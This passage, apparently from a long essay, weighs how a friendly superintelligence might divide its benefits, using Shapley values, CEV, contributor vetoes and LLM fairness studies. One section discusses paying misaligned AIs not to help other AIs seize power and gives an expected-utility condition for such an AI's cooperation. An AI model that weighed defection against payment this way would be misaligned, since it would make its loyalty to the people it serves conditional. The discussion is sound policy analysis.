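
She might also think the cap is too low. If the supply were 10,000 units, an ordinary share would be 999 units and hers would be 1,004, so her reward would be only half a per cent of an ordinary share. The AI could instead set the cap as a fraction of an ordinary share, so it grows with the supply. An egalitarian who objects to any difference in shares won't like that, but one who mainly worries about hardship has little reason to mind.

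### Three standards for allocation

Bostrom and colleagues propose a mixture of their own in the form of three standards, or "desiderata", for allocating the benefits of superintelligence:

- Universal benefit gives a share to everyone whom the transition puts at risk.
- Epsilon-magnanimity gives a tiny fraction of resources to values that people oppose mainly because of the cost. This could include a guaranteed income for every person, community and artistic projects, and help for wild animals.
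- Continuity avoids unnecessary upheaval in who holds wealth.

A guaranteed income would set a minimum, but none of these standards includes a reward for helpers. Universal benefit gives the farmer a share whether or not he helped. Continuity could protect a helper who was already rich, but it does nothing for a volunteer who gave up her savings.

Epsilon-magnanimity is the most promising of the three for helpers. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure which moral view is right could use a "moral parliament", in which each view has some influence. The parliament could then set aside a small reward fund for helpers, even if most of its members rejected the view that helpers deserve more. But the same reasoning could justify funds for many other moral views, so the AI would have to keep each fund small enough that together they didn't threaten the floor.

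## Measuring who helped and how much

The formula that combines a floor with a reward divides the reward fund equally among the helpers, which is fair only if they all helped equally. But one helper may have paid for a laboratory while another corrected a few typos. To reward contribution, a friendly AI would need a way to measure it.

### What would have happened without you

A natural way to measure how much someone helped is to compare the world as it is with the world as it would have been without them. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) calls the difference that person's counterfactual impact.

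Suppose a funder and two engineers build something worth 60 units. The project can't happen without the funder, but either engineer could do the work alone. If we measure each person's contribution by how much value would be lost if only that person were absent, the funder deserves credit for all 60 units and the engineers deserve none, even though the project needed at least one of them.

If the second engineer had never existed, the project would have needed both the first engineer and the funder. Each would then have an impact of 60, for a total of 120 units of credit on a project worth 60. Credits can also add up to zero. Sempere points out that neither Newton nor Leibniz had any counterfactual impact, because they invented calculus independently at about the same time. The AI could scale credits down when they add up to too much, but scaling would still leave Newton and Leibniz with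 none.

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a rescue with the same problem. Five people stand on a platform to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners, but the weight of four would be enough. No one of the five makes a difference, because the other four would have saved the miners anyway, even though the five together save them all.

Parfit handles such cases by looking at groups. He says the people who together produce a benefit are the smallest group who would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. Without the word "smallest", anyone could be counted in the group. For example, a poisoned man would have lived if his poisoner and Fred Astaire had both acted differently, but Astaire played no part in his death.

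Parfit admits that the rescue has no single smallest group, because any two of the five could have stopped it by staying away. In the example of the funder and the engineers, the smallest group is the funder alone, so the engineers still get nothing.

### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different way to divide a joint product. If the parties joined the project one at a time, each would get credit for whatever the project gained when they joined. A party's Shapley value is their average credit over every possible order of joining.

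| Order of joining | Funder adds | First engineer adds | Second engineer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder, first, second | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Funder, second, first | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| First, funder, second | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| First, second, funder | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Second, funder, first | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Second, first, funder | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **40** | **10** | **10** |

In general, if there are n parties and v(S) is what a group S could produce by itself, a party's Shapley value is the sum, over every group S that leaves them out, of

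[s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with them) − v(S)]

where s is the number of people in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before them. For the first engineer, the only group that matters is the funder alone. That group comes just before him in one order out of six, and a sixth of 60 is 10.

A good reason to use the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that meets all four conditions Shapley started from. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists them: the shares must add up to the total, a party who adds nothing to any group must get nothing, swapping the parties' names must not change what each role receives, and each party's share of two projects combined must equal the sum of their shares in each.

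Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced the conditions about combined projects and parties who add nothing with a single condition whose importance is easier to see. A party's share must not fall if what they add to every possible group stays the same or rises. Without this condition, a researcher could lose part of her reward by becoming more useful. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets this condition, treats interchangeable parties alike and shares out the whole total.

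With a reward fund of 10 units, the funder would get 6⅔ and each engineer 1⅔. The engineers might reasonably complain, since they may have worked for ten years while the funder signed a cheque. They get less because either could have replaced the other. The second engineer gets 1⅔ units even if he did none of the work, as long as he was available. In one of Sempere's examples, an organisation has one job and three qualified applicants. The organisation gets 75% of the credit and each applicant gets 8.33%, including the two it turns down.

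Whether the Shapley value gives people better incentives than counterfactual impact depends on what others have already decided. Sempere imagines Alice and Bob, who each have $1,000. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units or separately fund two projects worth 10 units each. If an AI rewarded counterfactual impact, each would get credit for 15 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so they would choose the joint project and produce 15 units instead of 20. If it rewarded Shapley value, each would get credit for 7.5 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so they would choose the separate projects.

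In another of Parfit's rescues, four people are already on their way to save the hundred miners. A fifth can join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself. If she joins, the five are interchangeable, so dividing the credit equally gives her 20 lives, compared with ten for going elsewhere. If she wants the larger reward, she will join a rescue that doesn't need her, and the ten others will die.

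### Who counts as a party

Now suppose the public could have blocked the AI, for example by electing a government that banned it, but didn't. If the public counts as a fourth party, there are 24 possible orders in which the parties could join. An engineer adds value only when the funder and the public have already joined and the other engineer hasn't, which happens in two of those orders. Each engineer therefore gets 5 units, and the funder and the public get 25 each.

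| Who counts as a party | Public | Funder | Each engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder and two engineers | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| The same, but the engineers form a union and act as one | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Funder, two engineers, and a public able to block | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| The same, but the public is nine countries, each able to block | 53.2 | 5.9 | 0.5 |

The funder's money and the engineers' code are the same in every row. Sempere found a similar effect in a made-up example about vaccination in India, where a charity's reminders raise the number of people vaccinated in a small state from 3 million to 3.5 million. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government is one party, but only about 45,000 if the government is ten agencies, all of them necessary.

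It might seem more neutral to count individuals. But the girl in Azerbaijan couldn't have stopped the project by herself, so as an individual she gets nothing. If instead each of the world's eight billion people had a veto, she would get exactly as much as the funder. (Each engineer would get about an eight-billionth of that, because the engineers can replace each other and she can't be replaced.)

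Egalitarians and supporters of reward disagree partly about whether the girl had a veto. An egalitarian who thinks the builders needed her consent will count her as a party, and the Shapley value will then give her a large share. She will get nothing if a supporter of reward leaves her out because he thinks they didn't need it. So the Shapley value can't settle their argument, though it may help two people who already agree on who the parties are.

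The AI can't avoid the problem by counting everyone who was physically able to stop the project. A man with a bomb could have stopped it, and he would get 25 units for not using it. To exclude him but include voters, the AI has to decide which ways of blocking a project are legitimate. Arbital gives a milder example, in which Fred pays for a superintelligence, Grace works on it and Evelyn decides not to oppose it. Evelyn deserves some credit if she gave up a lawful chance to stop it, but she has a much weaker claim if she just never thought about it.

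### The dead

I. J. Good, a British statistician who died in 2009, described in 1965 how a machine that could design better machines might set off an intelligence explosion. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, spent years campaigning for the control of nuclear weapons and died in 1964. Either may have made a friendly AI more likely, Good through his ideas and Szilard by helping people survive long enough to build one.

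Arbital would not count Good or Szilard when working out what humanity wants. It grants that Good contributed, but argues that "people who are still alive" is a simple boundary that includes everyone who could object now. The living can still decide to include Szilard if they think that would be fair.

That argument is about influence, and it doesn't show how to divide credit for benefits. Suppose the project worth 60 units couldn't have happened without Good's ideas. He then plays the same part in the calculation as the public did, and gets 25 units. The AI could give those units to his heirs, or to everyone alive, much as the argument from inherited knowledge suggests. If it leaves him out of the calculation because he is dead, the funder's share rises from 25 to 40, and it is hard to see why the funder should gain from his death.

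A reward that lapses at death gives researchers who expect to die before the singularity no selfish reason to help, but one that passes to their grandchildren might.

### People whose writing trained the models

Developers train language models on text written by an enormous number of people, most of whom never meant to help build one. Removing one person's blog would make no measurable difference to the finished model, even though there would be nothing to train it on without everyone's writing.

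The Shapley value can give each contributor a small amount of credit, but it also lets contributors cheat. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that when each extra piece of data adds less than the one before, a contributor never loses, and may gain, by copying her data and posing as two people. For example, suppose two bloggers explain the same idea equally well and the model needs only one explanation, worth 60 units. Each blogger gets 30. If one of them reposts hers under a second name, the credit is split among three apparent writers at 20 units each, and she collects 40.

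A superintelligence would probably notice when one person had copied another's work. It would still have to decide how much credit to give two people who independently wrote the same thing, or a teacher whose explanation thousands of pupils later repeated online in their own words.

If the writers received a substantial reward, most people who have used the internet would get a little of it. That would be more equal than rewarding engineers, but it would leave out people who can't write or have never been online, who are often among the poorest.

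### Luck, races and failure

Suppose a cleaner trips over a cable and shuts down a training run that would have produced a dangerous AI. Her impact is enormous, but she didn't mean to help. On Miller's view, she deserves no reward, because people deserve rewards only for what they intended and controlled. Paying her wouldn't encourage anyone to help, either.

A company that raced to build the AI is harder to judge. In the earlier example of two rival companies, skipping safety tests cut the chance of a friendly AI from 80% to 65%. If the AI turns out friendly anyway, the company can say that it built the AI everyone now benefits from, and that it saved lives by building it sooner. At 60 million deaths a year, bringing the AI forward by a year would save 39 million lives on average, allowing for the 65% chance. But the extra 15 percentage points of risk causes 1.2 billion deaths on average,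 about 30 times the number of lives saved.

The company might reply that if it had stopped, a worse company would have taken its place. Sempere answers one version of this excuse with an example in which ten people each release a harmful AI model, and the first release does all the damage, −10 million units. Each can truthfully say that the other nine would have released it anyway, so nobody's counterfactual impact is negative. The Shapley value assigns −1 million to each. This answer works when the ten are equally reckless. But if the company joined the race because it was more careful than its rivals, it may have made everyone safer, and the AI would have to work out how the race would have gone without it.

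Other people do everything right and fail, like a safety researcher whose approach didn't work while a colleague's did. Her failure may have helped a little by showing others what to avoid. Otherwise she contributed nothing to the result, even if her method looked as promising as his at the start.

Arbital suggests weighting contributors by some mix of what they actually did, what they could rationally expect to achieve, and how much they did compared with what they could have done. These measures often give the same contributor different weights.

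| Helper | By result | By reasonable expectation | By effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher whose method worked | Large | Large | Large |
| Researcher whose equally promising method failed | Almost none | Large | Large |
| Cleaner who tripped over the cable | Large | None | None |
| Company that raced and was lucky | Large | Negative | Large |
| Student who gave half her savings of $2,000 | Tiny | Tiny | Large |

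Judging by result is simplest, but it encourages people to gamble with everyone's lives. Judging by expected result doesn't, and it treats the two researchers alike. But if each dollar adds the same amount of safety, a billionaire who gives $10 million out of $10 billion gets 10,000 times as much credit as the student, even though he has given up only a thousandth of his wealth and probably won't notice.

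Measured by effort, the student counts for 500 times as much as the billionaire. This fits the intuition that sacrifice matters, but effort can't be the only measure, because someone who gave all his savings to an obviously hopeless scheme would outrank both of them. A mixture of measures seems sensible, but Arbital doesn't give the weights, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would determine them.

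### AI systems as contributors

Many engineers who work on AI now leave most of the coding to AI. *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. Before February 2025, the figure was in the low single digits. If Claude's successors help to build a friendly AI, perhaps they should count as contributors.

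The 80% is a share of lines of code, which is a poor measure of credit. Anthropic warns that counting lines measures quantity rather than quality, and that some of the other lines were generated automatically rather than written by people. People also still chose the goals. In one test, Claude-powered agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

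If a project needs both a person to set the goal and Claude to do the work, the Shapley value gives each of them half, regardless of who wrote the lines. If a rival company's model could have done the same work, the person is in the same position as the funder in the earlier example and gets two thirds, while Claude and the rival model get a sixth each. The division also depends on whether "Claude" means one version of the model, every version, or each of the thousands of copies running at once, and it isn't clear which to use.

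*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes rewarding AIs whose goals differ from ours if they cooperate when they could have helped other AIs seize power. The reward would come after the singularity, when people could easily check what each AI had done and give it a huge amount of whatever it wanted. The proposal, which deliberately argues one side to provoke disagreement, predicts that a friendly AI guided by human values would honor these debts because that would be right.

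An AI would cooperate if

U(pay) × p(humans win) > [U(takeover) − U(pay)] × p(its defection makes humans lose)

where U is how much the AI values an outcome, p(humans win) is the chance that humans win even if it defects, and winning without paying it is worth zero to the AI. Suppose that chance is 60%, and its help would raise it to 65%. If it values a takeover at 1, it will cooperate for any payment that it values at more than about 0.08. An AI that always wants more resources would still need a very large payment, but one that is easily satisfied might settle for a small corner of a galaxy.

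The proposal suggests making the payment proportional to how far the AI reduced the risk of catastrophe, compared with what it would have done if nobody had offered to pay. A generous version would give an AI that cut the risk by 10 percentage points control of 10% of all future resources. This is counterfactual credit again, so, strangely, an AI that was always going to cooperate earns nothing, while one that was tempted to betray everyone earns a fortune. The proposal says that well-behaved AIs may deserve something on ethical grounds, but calls the case for paying them very highly weaker.

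Some people may doubt that anyone can owe an AI anything, because if Claude has no experiences, it is hard to see how a payment could be good for it. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey were so uncertain that nobody can safely assume future AIs will have experiences, or that they won't.

The incentive argument doesn't depend on whether an AI feels anything, because an AI that acts on its expectations might respond to an offer either way. Whether Claude deserves a reward is a harder question. One argument against giving it credit for its work is that developers trained it to want to do that work. Rawls made much the same argument about hard-working people and their upbringing, so anyone who accepts Nozick's reply on behalf of the engineers needs another reason to reject it for Claude.

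### What a superintelligence could work out

A friendly AI would be better than any historian at reconstructing how people came to build it, but it might still not know what would have happened if a particular donor had not given $1,000 in 2011. Nobody recorded most of the conversations that mattered that year, and small changes can have large effects. Without her gift, an engineer might have missed the workshop where he met his future co-founder. The AI might only be able to give a wide range for how much she helped.

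The exact calculation is also long, because it covers every group the contributors could form. Thirty contributors can form more than a billion groups, and for 10,000 contributors the number of groups has over 3,000 digits. But people already estimate Shapley values by sampling random orders of joining, and an AI could do the same, so the calculation is probably a smaller obstacle than the missing evidence.

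Even if the AI knew exactly what would have happened in every case, it would still have to choose which case to compare with the real one to measure what the donor is owed. "Without the donor" could mean that she was never born, that she spent the $1,000 on a holiday, or that she gave it to a different charity. Her gift might look essential if the AI uses the first case but worthless if it uses the last.

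John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, thought there was sometimes no fact about who contributed more. When labour and nature are both necessary to make something, he wrote, asking which did more is like asking which half of a pair of scissors does more of the cutting. The Shapley value would give each blade half the credit. That is a reasonable way to divide a reward, but even a superintelligence wouldn't discover that split by examining the scissors.

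## Who should settle the division

If evidence cannot settle how to divide a reward, someone has to choose a rule. Readers of the 2011 thread disagreed about whether the programmers could choose it. One answered TwistingFingers's question with "Iff we program it to" ("iff" means "if and only if"). On this view, whether a friendly AI rewards its helpers depends on what its creators want and how well they build it.

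Another reader answered with a parody, asking whether a calculator would give 59 for 7 × 8 and replying that it would only if we programmed it to. But its designers don't decide what 7 × 8 is, and a machine that answers 59 fails as a calculator. The reader thought a friendly AI likewise does what is right, so it will reward its creators if that is right, but their wanting a reward doesn't make it right.

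The first reader thought there were many possible friendly AIs, only some of which would reward helpers. But the second thought people could build only a tiny fraction of them, because any attempt would either succeed perfectly or fail. In that reader's view, those AIs would all make the same choice about rewarding helpers, though nobody yet knew what it would be.

Their disagreement is partly about metaethics, the branch of philosophy that covers what words like "right" mean. Arbital describes a view on which someone who asks what is right is asking about her own extrapolated volition, meaning what she would want if she were fully informed and understood herself. On this view the answer is as fixed as the answer to a sum, so a pill that made her approve of murder wouldn't make murder right. This supports the comparison with a calculator, but Arbital also says that people are probably not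 all asking the same question. If "right" as a donor uses it favours reward, and as the farmer uses it does not, the AI still needs a way to combine their answers.

The programmers have to choose at least the first version of that method. Yudkowsky hoped that people's extrapolated wishes would then improve it. He didn't know whether all sensible starting points would lead to the same result or some would settle permanently into different ones. If some would, the first reader may be right that the programmers' choices affect whether anyone gets a reward, even if the second is also right that their wanting a reward doesn't justify it.

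### Builders who set their own reward

This gives the builders a conflict of interest. Suppose two ways of combining people's wishes look equally sensible, but one would give each builder a thousand extra shares. The builders might honestly come to believe that this one was better, as some people in Konow's experiments seem to have done with much smaller sums.

In another discussion, a LessWrong reader asked why the Singularity Institute's engineers would make an AI friendly to humanity instead of just to themselves, and wanted a better answer than a promise not to be supervillains. Someone replied that the engineers would gain very little by taking everything, because having seven billion times as much makes hardly any difference after the first thousand galaxies. The same person added that a quarrel over who should be king could prevent anyone from building the AI.

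That is true of an engineer who only wants to be comfortable, but not of everyone. Suppose an engineer has logarithmic utility and, as in the earlier example, considers death no worse than having one star. An equal share of 122 million stars is then worth about 27 doublings to him, and all 10^18 stars about 60. If he is selfish, he will try to take everything unless the attempt cuts the chance of success by more than 55%.

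An engineer who builds an AI to follow only his own extrapolated volition gives anyone who doubts his sincerity a reason to stop him, even if he has no wish to rule. He might think it unnecessary to include other people's volitions because, if he really wants everybody's wishes to count, the AI will make them count anyway. But other people can't check how sincerely he wants that.

For this reason, Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's goals. Suppose two teams are each trying to build an AI that serves only themselves. Sabotaging each other leaves each team with a 25% chance of success and a 50% chance that everyone dies. If they worked together on an AI for everybody, they would have a 70% chance of success. If a team values its own AI at 1 and the shared AI at 0.9, cooperating has an expected value of 0.63, while fighting has an expected value of 0.25, assuming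 the team gets nothing from its rival's AI.

However, a team could promise to include everyone while secretly building an AI for itself. People who deal with each other repeatedly can punish a cheat later, but here there might not be another chance. One reader hoped that the work would need ten thousand researchers, which would make such a secret hard to keep.

### Equal weight as a point of agreement

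Two people who have to meet in a strange city, but haven't agreed where, may both go to the main railway station because each expects the other to go there. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point, after Thomas Schelling. Arbital argues that giving equal weight to everyone's extrapolated volition is the Schelling point for a superintelligence. If Alice wants the AI to follow her wishes instead of Bob's, she needs support from Carol, Dennis and Evelyn. She might win them over by arguing that her considered wishes are closer to theirs than Bob's are, but then they might as well ask for their own wishes to count.

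People could agree to have an AI extrapolate everyone's wishes without agreeing about what is right. In one of Arbital's examples, the scientists Millikan and Nannikan disagree about the mass of an electron by a factor of a million. Neither wants an AI to adopt the other's figure or a compromise between the two, but they might agree to let it work out the mass from the evidence. Likewise, a donor who believes in reward and an egalitarian could both accept extrapolation, each expecting the result to support their view. They would find it much harder to accept if they had already seen the AI's answer.

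Arbital would also include people who have no power to object, such as small children and tribes that have never heard of AI. They will be part of the future, ignoring them would be unkind, and their relatives might take offence. Including them also keeps the rule for who counts simple. A girl in Azerbaijan with nothing to bargain with would get the same weight as the project's funder.

One of Arbital's commenters doubted that equal weight for the living was an especially obvious choice, and imagined five people making different proposals:

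- Alice would give equal weight to every living person.
- Bob would include every creature whose wishes the AI could plausibly extrapolate.
- Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their present influence.
- Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would include everyone who has ever lived.
- Evelyn, who has many children, would include the people who would have existed in future generations.

The commenter thought that if the aim was to prevent conflict, everyone should get enough influence to have no reason to break the agreement. Equal weight gives almost every researcher, investor and regulator a reason to break it. Suppose a regulator now has a millionth of all the influence over how AI turns out. Equal weight among 8.2 billion people would make her influence 8,200 times smaller. She might mind this a great deal if she cared what the rest of the world was like, though perhaps not if she only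 wanted a happy life.

This seems to be a good objection to treating equal weight as a natural bargain. But the alternative would reward people for being able to obstruct the project, whether or not they had helped it. A general who could bomb the data centre might have more influence than a donor who had given it her savings. When a LessWrong reader suggested including anyone with enough political clout to obstruct the project, another replied that this would encourage people to prove they had it.

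### Whether powerful people would accept it

In 2025, participants in an online discussion argued about whether giving everyone equal weight had any chance of happening. One supported a vote for each living person, mainly because almost any reasonable division would be far better than a fight for control of the AI. A complicated rule would be harder to agree on, and outsiders would find it harder to check whether the AI's instructions followed it.

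Another participant thought the idea was so implausible that it was hardly worth discussing, and expected a few powerful people, some of them representing countries, to negotiate an improvised division among themselves. The first participant found this implausible too, because other people would panic at such an unequal deal and race to build their own AI. Someone else asked whether anyone had made even a semi-rigorous case that racing would ruin the future.

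They also disagreed about how much to infer from democracy. The first participant saw giving everyone equal weight as a fairly small step, since many countries already give each adult a vote. A critic replied that governments had shared power because they needed productive citizens, and that China had shown a country could grow rich without sharing it. L Rudolf L has a similar worry about AI replacing labour. Another critic pointed out that nobody holds a referendum on whether to fire nuclear weapons. The first participant answered that a nuclear attack leaves no time for one, but people choosing an AI's values should have longer.

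Giving everyone equal weight could be the easiest rule for eight billion people to agree on and still have little chance of being adopted, because most of them won't be at the negotiations. A few governments negotiating among themselves would have other obvious compromises, such as equal shares for each country. If the United States and China each took half of the stars and divided their half equally among their citizens, each American would get about four times as much as each Chinese citizen, and people in other countries, such as Azerbaijan, would get nothing.

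### A yes-or-no vote for contributors

In Arbital's example, Fred, Grace and Evelyn, who respectively fund, build and tolerate the project, also worry about giving everyone equal weight. They fear that 90% of humanity might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation, and choose a world where people can own artificial minds as slaves and hurt them. Fairness to the 90% would then conflict with fairness to the slaves. Counting how strongly people feel wouldn't help if the slave owners enjoyed their power enough to outweigh everyone who objected.

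Arbital suggests a compromise that gives contributors a limited veto:

1. The AI works out what everyone alive would want, giving each person equal weight.
2. It works out what the contributors would want, weighting them by how much they contributed, and lets them vote yes or no on the first result. They can't amend it.
3. If they vote yes, the AI carries out the first result.
4. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
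5. The contributors vote yes or no on this fallback, and the AI carries it out if they vote yes.
6. If they vote no again, the AI shuts down safely and people reconsider what to do.

The AI tries to prevent bargaining at each stage. In the first, it extrapolates what people would want if they weren't worried about the contributors' check. In the second, it removes any thought the contributors have that voting no might get them something better, so that they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow. Otherwise, a contributor due 122 million stars could hold out for a billion.

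Alice might complain that the fallback leaves out the part of her that would have ignored everyone else. The contributors can reply that they are treating that part of her no worse than it would have treated them. If she objects to the shutdown, they can say that fairness doesn't require them to run a machine they would regret building.

The veto is a kind of reward, but it gives contributors influence instead of consumption. If everyone's considered wishes favour equal shares, a donor can't use her vote to add a bonus for donors, and she could hardly call an ordinary share of a good future too horrible to allow. The veto is more like insurance. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the majority would choose a future she finds unbearable. She and the other contributors can stop it, but the girl in Azerbaijan cannot stop a future that she finds unbearable, even though the builders risked her life.

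Arbital's page defends this difference on the grounds that nobody has to let others use their own power against them, not that contributors deserve it. This seems reasonable for engineers and funders who could still stop the project, but less convincing for someone who gave $1,000 in 2011 and has had no control over the project since. Weighting the vote by contribution also requires measuring contributions, which proved difficult, and a funder with most of the weight might decide the result alone.

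An egalitarian could ask for everyone to have the same veto. Eight billion vetoes would normally stop any project, but here the AI prevents people from using them to bargain, so only sincere horror counts. Still, some people might be sincerely horrified by a world in which anyone could leave their religion, and any one of them could block it.

A simpler check is to let someone look at the result in advance. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would answer only yes or no. Arbital's version puts the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that nothing beyond the answer gets out.

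The judge might catch a terrible mistake, but might also reject a good future for being strange. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that the federal government had abolished slavery, and even most abolitionists would be disgusted by marriages between black and white people. A judge who had spent decades raising money for the AI might be similarly shocked by how it treated donors, whether or not it gave them anything extra.

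### Leaving it to a chosen few

Another LessWrong user proposed extrapolating the values of only a small group of distinguished people, such as living Nobel laureates, excluding Peace Prize winners. The user doubted that anyone could scan eight billion brains in enough detail, thought a group with similar values would give a clearer answer, and trusted laureates more than the general public to be decent. Given the stakes, the user considered leaving everyone else out at the start a minor drawback.

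Commenters objected that laureates stand out mainly for their intelligence, and CEV is already based on what people would want if they were smarter. Nothing suggests that good scientists are unusually good people, and a small group with large egos could make bad decisions together. One commenter pointed out that a lottery would deal with the practical problem. A random sample of 1,000 people would usually estimate the share of humanity who favour rewarding helpers to within about three percentage points, without anyone having to decide who was wise.

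Nobel laureates as a group have also become less neutral on this question. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton won a share of the physics prize and Demis Hassabis a share of the chemistry prize, and both have contributed a great deal to modern AI. A group of laureates that included them would partly be deciding its own members' reward.

### A kind master

Under all these proposals, a superintelligence would still carry out the decision. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be disastrous for human freedom, however kind the AI was. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which one agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests, even if it never does.

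The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow points out that a pet with a kind owner may have the run of the house, but only for as long as the owner allows it. Ann likewise has her 122 million stars only for as long as the AI lets her keep them. Giving her more stars wouldn't make her any freer, and a donor's reward would depend on the AI's permission in the same way. Sparrow also expects people to pander to a superintelligence because they depend on it. Rewarding past helpers might encourage this, since everyone could see that people who pleased the AI had benefited.

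A guarantee that the AI will never want to harm anyone doesn't satisfy him, because it would still be able to. Citizens can be free under a government because they can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it, but they probably couldn't overthrow a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky might answer that CEV never hands humanity's future to an outside power, because the AI has to change its rules or shut itself down if people's extrapolated wishes require it. He also expected people to vote directly once they were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. But until then, a person's protests need not change anything if the AI has worked out that a wiser version of that person would approve. Even the contributors' vote belongs to their extrapolated selves. The Last Judge would be the only living person who could stop the AI by objecting, and only before it started.

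Sparrow concludes that people who take the risk of superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to do AI research at all, though he allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets. His objection doesn't help choose between equal shares and rewarding contributors, because people would keep either kind of share only as long as the AI allowed it. The objection is also less decisive for people whose governments already dominate them, since a kind master could be better than their current one.

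### What language models do with scarce goods

AI companies already write instructions for how their models should behave, but these cover power in much more detail than how to divide AI's benefits. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude expresses hope that people will share AI's economic benefits widely. It also tells Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that humanity should control how AI is used. Neither document contains a rule for rewarding the people who helped create AI.

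A language model has no class, nationality or childhood, which might make it seem well placed to judge such a rule. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, contrasts this with Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people set aside who they are. A model instead learns from text by people in a vast range of positions, which might give it a "view from everywhere". But Neuman warns that the model might just average the opinions in that text, or repeat the tolerant, cautious language its developers rewarded. A model that expected a reward for helping to build a friendly AI would also have a stake in the answer.

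Researchers have tested how models divide goods among people. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, illustrate the possible standards of fairness with three goods and two people. Suppose Ann values a clock at 45, a lamp at 20 and a rug at 35, while Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Standard | Ann gets | Ben gets | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
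| Equal satisfaction | Rug | Clock | 35 | 35 |
| Nobody prefers the other's goods | Clock | Lamp | 45 | 40 |
| Best result for the worse-off person | Clock | Lamp and rug | 45 | 65 |
| Largest total | Clock and rug | Lamp | 80 | 40 |

The first two divisions throw something away. Equal satisfaction is expensive here, because both people could be better off.

Hosseini and Khanna gave ten problems of this kind to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, running each problem 100 times per model. They compared the results with people's answers from an earlier study. In one problem, 32.6% of people chose the only division that satisfied everyone equally. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 runs, and the other models never did. Another problem included money, which 55.1% of people used to make everyone's satisfaction exactly equal. GPT-4o did so in 8% of runs, Gemini in 2%, and the other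 two never did.

These results don't show that the models preferred unequal divisions, because they may have had trouble finding equal ones. They often gave out the goods one at a time to whoever valued each most, and made mistakes in comparing values. When the models could choose from a list of divisions, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still hardly ever chose it, so difficulty finding an equal division can't be the whole explanation.

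Those models are now old. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6-Terra, in a different role. Each model played one of four pirates who had divided ten pieces of treasure, and had to say whether its share was acceptable or it wanted to swap with another pirate. In one question, the pirate valued his share at $73 out of a total of $236, more than a quarter.

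The researchers compared the models with 150 people who answered the same questions. In one comparison, when participants could see only their own share, people accepted it 80% of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted it 33% of the time. When they could see everyone's share, people accepted 86% of the time and the model 19%. The models usually accepted a division in which they preferred nobody else's share to their own, but they were much less willing than people to accept one that met only a weaker standard.

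This could be a problem if models negotiate for people, because there is often no way to divide whole objects that leaves nobody envious. Han and colleagues warn that a strict model might turn down a deal that the people it represents would have accepted. When a swap would have helped both sides, the models took it over 80% of the time, while people took it less than half the time. But most models never accepted a worse share to help another pirate, though a substantial fraction of people did.

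Neither study gave anyone a stronger claim because of need or past help, so neither shows whether a model would reward a donor. But in the second, Han and colleagues examined the reasoning of three models and found that the wording of a question can change which principle a model uses. When asked whether their own share was acceptable, without seeing how the others had divided the rest, the models mostly checked whether it was at least a quarter of the total value. When asked whether they wanted to swap, they mostly based their answers on how much they would gain, unless they already preferred their own share to everyone else's. People who ask a future AI how to divide its benefits could therefore influence the answer without meaning to.
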